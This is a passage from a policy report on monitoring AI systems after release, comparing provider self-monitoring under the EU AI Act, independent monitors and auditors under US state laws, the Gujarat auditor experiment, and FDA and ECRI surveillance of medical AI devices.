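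Expertise is harder for an authority to acquire. Gardhouse and colleagues report that the AI Office had 125 staff in late 2025, many of whom do work unrelated to enforcement. Its senior technical posts paid $52,000 to $109,000 a year, compared with $241,000 to $422,000 for senior experts at leading AI companies' European offices. A small maker of CV software cannot match those companies' salaries either, but its engineers already know the product.

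The saving is smaller than it may appear, because somebody has to do the blind reviews whoever runs the monitoring. If each review takes ten minutes, the fifty employers spend about 333 hours a month on their 2,000 cases, roughly the work of two full-time recruiters. By leaving the rest to the provider, the authority avoids paying for a second team of analysts and a second data system. The Act reduces the cost further for banks and makers of regulated products, which can build the new monitoring into systems they already run.

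### The case against

A provider that finds a breach may have to withdraw its product and explain itself to its customers. It can avoid this without falsifying anything. If its analysts reread the 40 wrong rejections and decide that half were borderline, the rate falls from 2% to 1% and the system complies. Some of those cases may really be borderline, and an inspector who saw only the final figure would have no reason to object. *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring*, which analysed the 2021 draft of the Act, called for stronger safeguards around internal checks and for verifiable criteria in place of vague concepts. The final Act still lets providers of hiring systems check their own systems.

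As a partial remedy, the employers could send their reviewed cases to the provider and the authority at the same time. The provider would still do the analysis, but it could not quietly change the figures. Article 72 does not require this. An authority with few analysts might never open the files, though it could still consult them after a complaint.

Existing checks rely heavily on documents and occasional visits. No notified body has to visit the CV provider, and the monitoring plan may go unread until an authority asks for it. Even if a notified body audited the provider once a year, the provider would release and replace twelve versions between visits.

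The public sees even less, because monitoring results do not appear in the EU database. An employer must tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system to help make decisions about them, but a rejected applicant cannot know whether a recruiter would have accepted her, so she has little reason to complain. Equality bodies could look for patterns on behalf of such applicants. Under the Omnibus, they request the documentation required by the Act through the market surveillance authority, which must obtain it from the provider or deployer if necessary. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that individuals also have no right to sue under the Act, though they can use other laws. The paper concludes that, with so little public information, supervision falls almost entirely on the authorities.

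### The study of 480 incidents

Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, looked for evidence of monitoring in real failures. They started with 1,365 records in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and failures, and limited the study to 2020–2026. A keyword search and manual review left 1,123 records relevant to governance after release. Removing cases of deliberate misuse and misinformation left 568, and removing scams, copyright disputes and other cases of little relevance left 480.

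An automated search of the reports and database entries then looked for signs that companies had met nine provisions from the AI Act, EU data protection law and a voluntary US framework. Words such as "recall" or "shutdown" suggested that a company had withdrawn a system. In 77.1% of the incidents, the search found no evidence of the monitoring that Article 72 requires. Internal monitoring had detected only 24 incidents, or 5%. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators and court cases had revealed the other 456.

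Among the 24 incidents, 87.5% counted as at least partly compliant with Article 72, compared with 5.3% of the others. Mumtaz and colleagues take this as a sign that internal monitoring may improve compliance, but warn that companies with good monitoring may simply be better run. A more basic problem is that how an incident came to light was one of the two criteria used to judge compliance with Article 72, so incidents that companies had detected themselves were likely to score better whatever else the companies had done.

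The 77.1% figure does not show that these companies broke the law. The high-risk requirements had not begun to apply when the incidents happened, and some happened before the Act existed. The sample also covered many countries and was not limited to systems the Act classes as high-risk.

Even with a law in force, the lack of a public record would prove little. Companies do not have to publish the technical documentation that contains the monitoring plan, and a journalist describing a harmful decision may have no reason to mention the plan. The study nevertheless counted a lack of evidence as non-compliance with Article 72. It took a more cautious approach to data protection law, classifying 92.2% of the 219 relevant incidents as having insufficient evidence.

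The selection of incidents also matters, because faults that a company finds and fixes privately rarely appear in a public database. Suppose there are 1,000 faults. Companies find 800, of which 1% become public, and outsiders find 200, of which 75% become public. The database would then contain 8 faults found by companies and 150 found by outsiders. Companies would account for only 5% of the public cases, as in the study, even though they had found 80% of all the faults. The real proportion could be far lower than 80%, and it cannot be worked out from the database. But outsiders find most of the failures that become public, which is a good reason to give complaints and outside research a formal place in the system.

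### How common the design is

Governments elsewhere also rely heavily on companies to check themselves. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examines rules in jurisdictions it classes as having no developer of the most advanced models, including the EU, the UK, Japan and Brazil. Sixteen of the twenty had provisions on evaluating general-purpose AI, for a total of 136. Ninety of these provide for self-assessment and thirty allow assessment by an independent third party; some allow either. Only six of the 136 are in binding law.

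These numbers describe what governments have written down, and a jurisdiction with many short guidelines counts for more than one with a single strong law. New South Wales alone has thirteen provisions. The survey also includes testing before release, and "self-assessment" can mean a deployer checking its own use or a developer checking its own model. The survey is therefore evidence that self-checking is the usual choice, but it cannot show how well self-checking works for a hiring system after release.

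The independent checks that Schwab and colleagues did find mostly come from older fields of regulation. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates tells financial institutions to have qualified outsiders review the cybersecurity of their AI suppliers every year, much as they would check any other supplier. Eleven of the jurisdictions have a public body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's can act on what it finds.

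## Independent monitors: appointment, payment and checks

An independent monitor, instead of the CV provider, would combine the employers' reports and decide whether the system has passed its 1% limit. This does not guarantee honest results, because a monitor that hopes to keep its contract has much the same reason as the provider's own analysts to call a wrong rejection borderline. A lot therefore depends on who appoints the monitor, who pays it and who checks its work.

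### From licence to removal

The authority first decides who may act as a monitor. California's SB 813, which became law in September 2026, provides for a similar decision about independent verification organizations (IVOs), although these need not watch a system continuously. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), each applicant submits its qualifications and the measurements and methods it proposes to use. The state considers whether the applicant has enough technical staff and is free of the assessed company's control. A monitor of hiring systems might have to explain how it trains the recruiters who carry out blind reviews.

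Once matched with a system, a monitor needs evidence. For the CV screen, that means the baseline, the reviewed cases and notice of every new version. Illinois gives auditors of the largest AI developers access to all materials they reasonably need, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). The committee also describes a proposal by the AI company Anthropic under which outside evaluators would see the developer's unredacted risk report and use its most capable models. The evaluators would have to protect confidential information but could otherwise publish their concerns, including complaints about how the developer had treated them. Without that freedom, a monitor could do little about an obstructive provider except write to the authority, which might not reply.

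Somebody also has to check the monitor. Suppose the employers' recruiters find 40 wrong rejections, and the monitor rereads them and reclassifies 20 as borderline. The authority could mix those 20 with 20 ordinary cases and give them to another recruiter who hasn't seen either verdict. At ten minutes a case, this check would take less than seven hours. It would catch a monitor that was reclassifying real errors as borderline, but not errors that the first recruiters had missed. To find those, the authority would also need to reread a random sample of the other rejections.

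A monitor that fails these checks can lose its licence. SB 813 requires the state to write removal procedures that cover misrepresentation, conflicts of interest, poor records and lapses in cybersecurity. A companion law, AB 1405, sets up a public register of AI auditors and requires the state to give an auditor written notice and a chance to fix or contest the problem before removing it from the register (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). Neither law covers what happens to the auditor's clients. This would be a serious gap for continuous monitoring. If a monitor served fifty employers, they would have nowhere to send their cases until a successor took over. The authority should name the successor on the day it removes the old monitor, and require the old monitor to hand over its records.

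### Who chooses and who pays

Providers in the EU already choose their own notified body when they need one, and a provider could choose its monitor in the same way. It knows what expertise its product requires, it can compare prices, and it can replace a monitor that is slow or incompetent. But it can also replace a monitor for being strict. If a monitor has 20 clients that each pay $100,000 a year, an alarm that drives one away costs it 5% of its income, and the other 19 will probably hear about the alarm too.

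If the authority assigned the monitor, perhaps by drawing lots among those with the right licence, the monitor would no longer lose work by being strict. But a monitor with guaranteed work has less reason to improve its methods, and a provider could be stuck with one that did not understand its product. A fixed term of, say, three years would limit both problems. The provider could object to a monitor that also worked for a competitor, but it could not dismiss its monitor halfway through the term.

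Who pays a monitor is a separate choice from who appoints it. A provider might pay a monitor the authority had assigned, and could then pressure it by disputing invoices or paying late. SB 813 lets an IVO accept reasonable market rates from the company it assesses, as long as neither the payment nor its amount depends on the result. This rules out a bonus for a clean report, but the IVO may still hope to be hired again, which is probably the stronger influence.

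With a common fund, every provider pays a levy and the authority pays the monitors. This keeps monitors from depending financially on any one provider, and Anthropic's proposal includes government or pooled funding for the same reason. Thirty providers paying an average of $100,000 would raise $3 million a year, and the authority could set aside 5%, or $150,000, for back-checks. Larger providers could pay more and small ones less. The weakness is that somebody has to set the monitors' fees. If the fees are too low, monitors will do less thorough work, and a government that wants less supervision can quietly let the fund run down.

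### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on these choices comes from factories. Gujarat, a state in western India, required plants with a high potential to pollute to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor measured pollutants in the plant's air and water and reported the results to the state pollution board, which could close plants that broke the limits. Each plant chose its auditor and paid the fee.

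Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the board for two years to test a different system. They randomly put about half of 473 plants under new rules, while the rest continued as before. Under the new rules, plants no longer chose their auditors. Auditors were assigned to plants at random and received a fixed fee from a central pool. Technical staff from engineering colleges repeated the auditors' measurements at a random sample of plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were close to the repeated ones.

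Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine dust and soot), but independent measurements put the true figure at 59%. A suspicious number of reported readings fell just below the legal limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard.

The plants' emissions then fell by 0.21 standard deviations compared with plants under the old rules, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants. This average is modest, but the worst polluters, which the board was most likely to punish, made the largest cuts.

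Some auditing firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more truthfully under the new ones. The false reports therefore cannot be blamed on a few dishonest firms that stricter licensing would have kept out. But the plants received all the changes together, so the experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, central payment or back-checks. A government that adopted only one of these changes might not get the same result.

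### What carries over to AI

If a client can replace the monitor of its CV software, that monitor has much the same conflict of interest as an auditor in Gujarat. The experiment suggests that a licence and a code of ethics would not be enough to keep the monitor honest.

Back-checks should be easier for AI systems than for factories. Two honest measurements of a factory's emissions can differ because emissions change from day to day, but a second recruiter can read exactly the same stored job application as the first. If the provider has kept the old version of the AI system, the authority can also run the application through it again.

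The standard is less clear, though, because recruiters have to judge whether an applicant is qualified, while an instrument can measure dust in milligrams. If two careful recruiters disagree on 5% of cases, they will disagree on 100 of the 2,000, five times the 20 wrong rejections that the limit allows. A back-check could then make an honest monitor look as if they had falsified results, or let a dishonest one pass off false results as ordinary disagreement. Written criteria for each job would help, as would a third reviewer for disputed cases. Paying monitors for accuracy, as in Gujarat's second year, would be risky until reviewers agreed more often.

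Random assignment also needs enough monitors that could do the same job. That seems achievable for hiring software. For the most capable general-purpose models, perhaps only three organisations would have the necessary skills and security, so a developer would draw the same one about every third year. The monitor's staff might also hope for a job with the developer, which random assignment can't prevent. The final version of AB 1405 only stops individuals from seeking or accepting a job with the company while they are working on its audit. An earlier version barred auditors from taking one for 12 months after the audit.

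The fall in pollution depended on the board as well as the auditors, because plants had reason to fear how the board might respond to an accurate report. Similarly, a truthful monitor of the CV screen would have less effect if the authority never acted on the monitor's alarms.

### Whether the assessor should also monitor

The assessor already knows the baseline, so it could start monitoring on the day of release, while a new monitor might need weeks to learn the system. The assessor's reluctance to contradict its own certificate would depend on where the fault comes from.

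Version 5's errors would not embarrass the assessor much, since it certified version 1 and an update caused the problem. The assessor might even gain from raising the alarm, because the provider may need a new assessment. By contrast, the system in the earlier example that rejects every qualified applicant with a particular disability had that fault from the start, and the assessor missed it because it checked only the overall error rate. If the assessor were also the monitor, it could go on missing the fault without hiding anything, just by using the same measure. A separate monitor would be more likely to question whether that measure was adequate.

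Nobody knows in advance which kind of fault will turn up, so it is safer to have a separate monitor that receives the assessor's full baseline and can ask the assessor questions. Where experts are too scarce for that, one body could both assess and monitor the system if another organisation examined it from scratch every year or two, choosing its own tests.

Connecticut has planned a pilot in which the same independent verification organization (IVO) would verify an AI model and then monitor and reassess it (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026). The state could withdraw an IVO's approval if a model it had verified caused the kind of harm that verification was supposed to prevent, and if the harm reflected a material deficiency in the IVO's methods. This rule gives an IVO a strong reason to verify carefully, but also a reason to keep quiet about its mistake once a faulty model is in use. A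 state could reduce that temptation by treating an IVO more leniently when it promptly reports its own mistake.

### Finding faults and repairing them

A monitor that finds a fault often understands it well enough to suggest a fix. If it also sells the fix, it can profit from exaggerating the fault, and it later has to judge whether its own repair worked. Accounting firms faced a similar problem. In 2000 Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and about $27 million for other services to it. After Enron collapsed, the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the listed companies they audit.

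AB 1405 makes a similar distinction for AI auditors. Where appropriate, the auditor's report describes measures that would reasonably address each deficiency. But an auditor may not evaluate a system, process or control that it materially designed, developed, implemented or operated for the client. An auditor can therefore recommend a better procedure for testing updates, but if it builds the procedure, someone else has to audit it. The rule probably doesn't stop an auditor from returning to the same client every year, because the client's controls are not the auditor's own work.

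For the CV screen, the monitor would send the provider the 40 wrong rejections and the version behind each one. The provider's engineers would find the cause and choose between restoring version 4 and repairing version 5. The monitor would then check new cases to see whether the rate of wrong rejections had fallen. Splitting the work this way takes some extra time, since the engineers may have to rediscover what the monitor's staff had already guessed. The monitor can share its guess, as long as it does not take payment for the repair or promise in advance to approve it.

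### Regulatory markets

So far the authority has decided what the monitor must look for and, to some extent, how. Clark and Hadfield (2019), in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, propose leaving the methods to private regulators. The government would set the outcomes it wanted and license private bodies to achieve them. AI companies would have to buy regulation from a licensed body of their choice. For hiring software, the government might set the 1% limit. One private regulator might enforce it with blind reviews, while another developed a cheaper test with artificial applications. If the cheaper test worked as well, providers would move to it without the government having had to develop it.

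The main attraction of private regulators is speed, because detailed technical rules written by officials may be out of date within a year. Private regulators could also pay experts more than an authority can, and would have a commercial reason to improve their methods.

IVOs are a version of this idea. Fathom, a philanthropically funded advocacy group that sponsored SB 813, describes the model in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*. Government sets the outcomes, and licensed organisations compete to verify that AI companies meet them. Companies choose whether to take part, whereas Clark and Hadfield would make participation compulsory. They would join to gain a trusted mark and greater legal certainty. Those benefits may attract careful providers, but a provider that suspected its CV-screening tool of discriminating would have good reason to stay out.

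Competition could also encourage leniency. If three private regulators offer equally good methods and one of them rarely raises an alarm, providers have a reason to choose it. Clark and Hadfield propose that the government supervise the regulators, measure whether they achieve the required outcomes and withdraw the licences of those that do not. This works best when the government can measure the outcome directly. It can count car crashes, for example, but it would learn about wrong rejections mainly from the private regulator's own reviews, so it would need back-checks as well. Outcomes are also a poor test when the disasters to be prevented are very rare, because even a careless regulator could go years without one.

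The Connecticut plan weakens this safeguard by letting each applicant propose its own definition of acceptable risk, including the measurements and target levels. The commissioner of consumer protection can refuse an applicant whose targets are too low, but only if the commissioner recognizes the problem. If the state set one minimum standard for each kind of risk, IVOs could compete on how to verify compliance without competing on how much risk to accept.

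Capture happens more slowly, as supervisors come to share the outlook of the companies they deal with every day. Private regulators are also vulnerable to it, and a large one could gain influence over the authority that licenses it. The threat of losing a licence addresses both concerns, but it is credible only if other bodies can take over the work. If one of two licensed monitors watches half the market, the authority will hesitate to close it down. The authority also needs its own staff to supervise the monitors. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) reports a state estimate of $5–10 million a year just to run the register of auditors under an earlier, somewhat different version of the bill.

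The most immediate objection is the shortage of experts. Business groups including the California Chamber of Commerce called the AI auditing profession "virtually non-existent" in a letter that the assembly committee quotes. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) also objected that a blueprint for a US federal framework called for third-party audits that rely on methods nobody has yet developed. Supporters can reply that a profession grows once the law creates demand for it, and several of the new laws allow time for this. Illinois gives developers until 2028, and California gives auditors until 2029. This reply is more convincing for CV software than for frontier models. Monitoring CV software takes trained recruiters, a statistician and a few engineers, all of whom exist already. People who can judge whether a frontier model would help someone build a biological weapon are much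 harder to find, and many of them work for the developers.

Separate licences in every state could make the shortage worse. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both California laws partly because they might add to regulatory fragmentation, while OpenAI supported them. The evaluation of Connecticut's pilot must recommend legislation for Connecticut and other states to recognise each other's schemes where that makes sense.

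### The US audit laws and bills

The American laws deal mainly with audits. An auditor examines a company at one point in time, often by looking at its procedures and records. If it visits in January, it will not notice a fault that appears in February until its next visit. It also matters whether the auditor must report its findings to the authority or only to the company.

Illinois has the strictest requirement in force or due to take effect. The state's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, or SB 315, requires large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Like New York's RAISE Act, it applies to large frontier developers, so it would not cover a typical maker of CV software. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and the audits begin a year later (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level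 Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

The auditor judges whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, explains any material deviations and assesses the company's internal controls. The report must disclose the auditor's methods and any conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it. According to Cooley, the developer then has 30 days to send the report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general and to publish a summary and a redacted version. The developer must separately report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, but a lesser breach that the auditor discovers can wait for the annual report.

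California has passed a law regulating AI auditors, but it does not require anyone to hire one. From 1 January 2029, AB 1405 bars unregistered people from selling or conducting a "covered AI audit", which examines the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. The auditor gives the client a report, which must describe the limits of the audit, including any gaps in the auditor's access. This should make it harder to present a superficial check as a thorough one. But the law sets no interval between audits and does not require the auditor to alert the state to a breach. The assembly committee noted in July 2026 that several California bills had proposed compulsory independent audits, but none had become law with that requirement. One draft of the state's frontier AI law would have sent the results of yearly audits to the attorney general.

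SB 813 is also voluntary. An IVO reports every year to the state and the legislature on its own methods, governance and funding, but not on breaches by its clients. In court, an audit that follows the state's standards would count as relevant evidence but would not settle the case. The version the assembly committee examined in the summer would have required the state to consider whether an IVO could decide when a system needed ongoing monitoring. The final text omits that criterion, though it still refers to systems "in operation".

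Connecticut comes closest to continuous monitoring. Its pilot would run from July 2027 to June 2030 with up to five IVOs. They would have to describe their procedures for ongoing monitoring, reassess a model after a material change to its training data, setting or intended use, and suspend the verification if necessary. An employer could trigger a reassessment by moving the CV screen from office workers to nurses. Each IVO would share data with the attorney general and send an annual report. The analysis mentions no duty to raise an urgent alarm, but the attorney general could probably ask for one because he decides how IVOs share their data.

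A provider that joined the pilot could use its verification as evidence when a private person sued it for injury or property damage, but not if it had ignored a correction the IVO required. This gives providers a sensible incentive to act on a monitor's findings. Sources disagree about which bill contained the pilot. The April analysis places it in SB 5, which became law on 27 May 2026 according to Hunton's *Connecticut Signs Comprehensive AI Bill into Law* (2026). A press release from Fathom places it in HB 5222.

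Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft federal bill in June 2026 that would send audit results directly to the government. According to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Department of Commerce, would license IVOs and receive their reports. Large developers would have to hire an IVO twice a year for what the California committee calls ongoing verification. These audits would be more frequent than in Illinois, but they would not amount to continuous monitoring. An IVO "may refer" violations to the US attorney general, or to state attorneys general who have asked for referrals, but it would not have to. It would be immune from claims over losses caused by a model it had audited. That might persuade more organisations to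 enter the market, but it would also remove one of the penalties for careless work.

| Law or proposal | Who must hire an auditor or IVO | Audit or continuous monitoring | Must the auditor or IVO alert the authority? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 1405 | Nobody | Audits at no fixed interval | No, it reports to the client |
| California SB 813 | Nobody | Assessments at no fixed interval | No, its yearly report covers its own methods and funding |
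| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Yearly audit | No, the developer forwards the report within 30 days |
| Connecticut pilot | Nobody | Ongoing monitoring, with reassessment after material changes | It shares data and reports yearly, but has no stated duty to send urgent alarms |
| Obernolte-Trahan draft | Large frontier developers | Audits twice a year | It must report its audits, but may choose whether to refer violations |

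All five would let the company choose its own auditor or IVO, and none sets up a common fund, so they keep the two features of the old Gujarat system that the experiment removed. The federal draft would also override state laws that specifically target the development of AI models for three years after it passed. Illinois's yearly audit would probably be overridden, but state rules on how employers use a CV screen would still apply. Obernolte and Trahan have since introduced a successor, the FRONTIER Act, which LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists as pending in a House committee.

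## Monitoring run or commissioned by a regulator

The American audit laws leave private bodies to collect evidence, but in medicine public bodies have collected it for decades, using their own staff or paying others to do it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does both. It decides whether drugs and many medical devices can be sold, then monitors them for harm once patients use them. Its device rules also cover much of medical AI.

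### Waiting for reports and searching records

Passive surveillance relies on other people to notice harm and report it. A nurse sees a pump deliver too much of a drug, the hospital tells the manufacturer or the FDA, and an analyst looks for similar reports. This costs little and can reveal harms nobody had thought to look for. It fails when the nurse doesn't recognise the problem or has no time to report it.

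In active surveillance, analysts choose a product and a possible harm, search health records for everyone who used the product, and count how many of them suffered the harm. They then do the same for similar patients who used something else. Suppose 60 of 200,000 patients on a new drug develop a liver injury, compared with 20 of 100,000 on an older one. The rates are 0.03% and 0.02%, so the new drug's rate is 50% higher. The analysts still have to rule out other explanations, such as doctors giving the new drug to sicker patients. Passive surveillance could not produce either rate, because nobody files reports about patients who weren't harmed.

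A telephone line for applicants rejected by the CV screen would be passive surveillance, and it would work poorly because applicants rarely know whether they should have passed. An authority that collected the reviewed cases from all fifty employers every month would be doing active surveillance.

### The US systems for drugs and devices

Drug companies must tell the FDA about serious side effects they learn of, while doctors and patients can report them voluntarily. Device manufacturers have had to report malfunctions, injuries and deaths since 1984. A 1990 law extended the duty to distributors, hospitals and nursing homes, according to *Medical Device Reporting*, a 1997 review by the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Congress exempted distributors later in 1997, but importers must still report.

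Sentinel, the FDA's active system, came later. Becker's ASC Review's *FDA Awards Contract to Develop Sentinel System Pilot* describes how the agency paid Harvard Pilgrim Health Care, a health insurer, to develop a pilot that would draw on health records, insurance claims and medical registries. Coded records miss some harms. A claim may show that a patient received an asthma drug and later saw a doctor, but nightmares may be mentioned only in the doctor's notes. TechTarget's *FDA Selects Cerner Enviza to Develop EHR AI Tools for Drug Safety* reports on a two-year project to search such notes for possible mental health effects of the asthma drug montelukast. A Sentinel centre headed by Harvard Pilgrim and the hospital group Mass General Brigham, rather than the FDA, chose the company that led this work, according to FedScoop's *Oracle Cerner signs AI contract with FDA focused on improving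 medicines*.

| Products and method | Where the evidence comes from | Who analyses it |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs, passive | Compulsory reports from companies, voluntary ones from doctors and patients | The FDA |
| Drugs, active (Sentinel) | Health records, insurance claims and registries | The FDA with research institutions and contractors |
| Devices, passive | Compulsory reports from manufacturers, importers and hospitals | The FDA |
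| AI devices, active (planned) | Data from hospitals that volunteer | The nonprofit ECRI, under an FDA contract |

The FDA keeps the legal power to act, whoever does the analysis. For example, it can require a new warning on a drug or order the recall of a dangerous device. When it needs more evidence about a device, Section 522 of the main US law on drugs and devices lets it make the manufacturer collect and analyse data. Coleman (2025) notes in *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* that the FDA has described this authority as limited and has said it lacks the resources to expand such work much.

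### How much goes unreported

The best-known measurement of under-reporting comes from GAO's *Medical Devices* (1986), which surveyed a representative sample of US community hospitals about the most significant problems staff had with ten devices in 1984. The hospitals described almost 1,200 problems, 99% of which had never reached the FDA.

Hospital staff told no one outside the hospital about roughly half of the problems. They told manufacturers or distributors about most of the others, usually by word of mouth, and almost none of this information reached the FDA. Harm to a patient made little difference to reporting, and hospitals told an outsider about fewer than half of the problems that had injured someone. Slightly more than half of the health professionals surveyed did not know that the FDA had a reporting system.

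The figure covers a period before manufacturers had to report problems, and it includes minor faults. Injuries occurred in 9% of the problems, although 37% could have caused serious injury or death. GAO accepted that the FDA might not need to hear about every fault, but judged that a system that missed 99% of them could not work. GAO expected the new duty on manufacturers to help only slightly, because manufacturers cannot report problems that hospitals have not told them about.

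Compulsory reporting brought in many more reports. The FDA had received about 2,500 a year under the voluntary system, and GAO counted about 18,000 a year in the first three years of the new one. But GAO (1989) found that only about a quarter of the manufacturers the FDA expected to report did so in any given year. Some of the others may have had nothing to report, and GAO could not establish how many were breaking the rule.

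Reports from manufacturers almost quadrupled again between the late 1980s and the early 1990s, but GAO concluded in 1997 that the FDA did not systematically make sure that reported problems received prompt attention, so the reports were not giving the early warning that Congress had wanted. An authority that makes fifty employers report every wrong rejection would need enough analysts to read the reports.

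For AI, the difficulty starts earlier, because staff may not realise that anything has gone wrong. In a survey of 124 people published in August 2026 by ECRI, a US nonprofit that studies health care safety, 31% had seen an AI tool produce a wrong output and another 35% were unsure whether they had. Nine percent, about eleven people, said an error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. The survey was small and did not measure what share of errors were reported, but people who are unsure whether an output was wrong are unlikely to report it, however simple the form.

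### Why a count of reports is not a rate of harm

The number of reports depends on three things:

reports = number of uses × harms per use × share of harms reported

Device reports rose from 2,500 to 18,000 in a few years largely because a change in the law led manufacturers to report a larger share of harms. The total can therefore be a misleading measure of danger, since devices are very unlikely to have become seven times as dangerous in that time.

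An authority cannot tell which of two AI tools is more dangerous from the number of reports alone. It also needs to know how often each tool is used and what share of harmful errors hospitals report. Suppose it has 40 reports of harmful errors with tool A, which reads chest X-rays, and 10 with its competitor, tool B. If hospitals used A on two million X-rays and B on 50,000, there were 20 reports per million uses for A and 200 for B. But if A's hospitals reported only one in twenty harmful errors and B's hospitals reported half, there were really 800 harmful errors with A and 20 with B, which is 400 per million uses for each tool.

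Drug regulators rarely know what share of harms is reported, and often have only a rough idea of how often a drug is used. They partly get around this by comparing the reports for different drugs. If 3% of the reports about one drug mention liver failure, compared with 1% for all other drugs, the drug deserves a closer look. This comparison can pick out a suspicious kind of harm, but it can't show how likely that harm is. It would also miss a drug that caused proportionally more of every kind of harm, since each kind would still make up the same share of its reports.

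An authority could do better with AI, because a provider that runs its system online can usually count every use and send the authority monthly totals for each version at little cost. This would fill in the first unknown. The share of harms reported would still be a guess unless somebody reviewed a random sample of cases, as the recruiters do for the CV screen. In 1986, after looking at how other agencies monitored hazardous technologies, GAO similarly suggested that a representative sample of hospitals report device problems directly to manufacturers. The health department replied that a 1980 attempt had never fully started because hospitals were reluctant to take part and money was short.

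### AI devices in American hospitals

AI devices are subject to the same registration and harm-reporting rules as other medical devices, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, but the reporting form suits them badly. The American Hospital Association's *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices* points out that the form has categories only for malfunctions, injuries and deaths, and suggests adding fields for the algorithm's stability and for differences between the patients whose data trained it and those it is now used on. If a tool that used to miss 5% of tumours starts to miss 8%, a radiologist would not notice a malfunction on any single scan.

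Sentinel's methods for monitoring drugs would not transfer easily to AI software. A pharmacy claim lists the drug and the date, but a hospital record may show that a patient had an X-ray without showing that software helped to read it, let alone which version. If the software missed a tumour, the later record may show only a late diagnosis.

Someone monitoring a device who found poor outcomes at one hospital would also seldom know what outcomes to expect, because few devices have been tested for their effect on patients. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, examined every AI device the FDA had let onto the market by December 2025. Only 34 had links to a registered trial that followed patients forward in time, and three had studies of outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. Not every product needs a study of patient outcomes, because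 software that measures the size of a heart chamber can do its job correctly whether or not patients live longer.

In September 2025 the FDA asked for public comments on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use. Some manufacturers replied that the agency should rely on what they already do. RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices* quotes arguments for using the quality systems that the law already requires, which cover customer feedback, complaints and faulty products. This would be the cheapest option, but it would leave the FDA with the weaknesses of monitoring by the provider, because a complaints file contains only what somebody noticed and chose to send in.

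### The contract with ECRI

The FDA has since chosen to pay for outside evidence. On 3 December 2026 ECRI (2026) announced that it had won an FDA contract to monitor how AI-enabled devices perform in the real world. Two weeks earlier its chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, had described the work more modestly, saying that ECRI would help develop a way to evaluate the devices and was looking for hospitals to help build it (Health Data Management, *ECRI says it will work with the FDA*, 2026). He gave no timetable, price or names of hospitals.

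*FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026), a post on a medical AI blog, reports that participating hospitals will form an advisory group and that ECRI will analyse twelve months of data from devices in use. The results will go into public dashboards and independent evaluation reports. ECRI will recruit hospitals until March 2027, so if the twelve months start only then, the full results cannot appear before spring 2028.

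So far the US has only a contract and a plan, and ECRI still has to find the hospitals and agree with them on what to measure. If ECRI finds that a device has become less accurate, it can publish the result and tell the FDA, but only the FDA can order a recall or a Section 522 study. Hospitals can act sooner by switching the device off, and Schabacker urged them to decide in advance who has the authority to do so.

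The hospitals' choice of devices will affect what the system can detect. Yesil puts the number of authorised AI devices at more than 1,600. If twenty hospitals each supplied data on ten devices, with no overlap, the system would cover 200 devices, but nobody could tell whether a bad result came from the software or from the one hospital reporting on it. If all twenty chose the same ten, results could be compared well across hospitals, but more than 99% of devices would go unmonitored. It would make sense to start with a few widely used devices that could do serious harm.

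Hospitals that volunteer may also be unusual, since one that can spare staff to extract data probably checks its AI tools more carefully than most. The American Hospital Association told the FDA that monitoring must account for limited resources, especially at rural hospitals and those that serve many poor patients, according to 24x7's *AHA Urges FDA to Adopt Risk-Based Oversight*. These hospitals may treat patients quite unlike those in a device's training data, so monitoring without them would miss some of the most likely failures. The FDA could pay them to take part.

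ECRI also runs a separate, passive system called the Problem Reporting Network, which has let hospitals report faulty devices free of charge and in confidence since 1972. In 2026 ECRI extended it to AI errors. Its experts investigate each report and follow up with the person who sent it. The FDA already buys this kind of information about drugs. ECRI's *ISMP Awarded FDA Contract to Support Medication Error Prevention* describes an agreement under which an ECRI company gives the agency anonymous reports of medication errors and analyses their causes. Staff may be more willing to admit a mistake to such a body than to a regulator, but the FDA cannot easily question people who report anonymously.

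### The UK's National Commission

On 10 September 2026, the UK's medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, published a commission's recommendations for regulating medical AI. MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026) groups them under three aims: proportionate regulation throughout a product's life, responsibility across the whole health system, and trust, transparency and predictability. The commission's chairs, a hospital doctor and a general practitioner, write that people want accountability to remain clear and their concerns to be heard and acted on.

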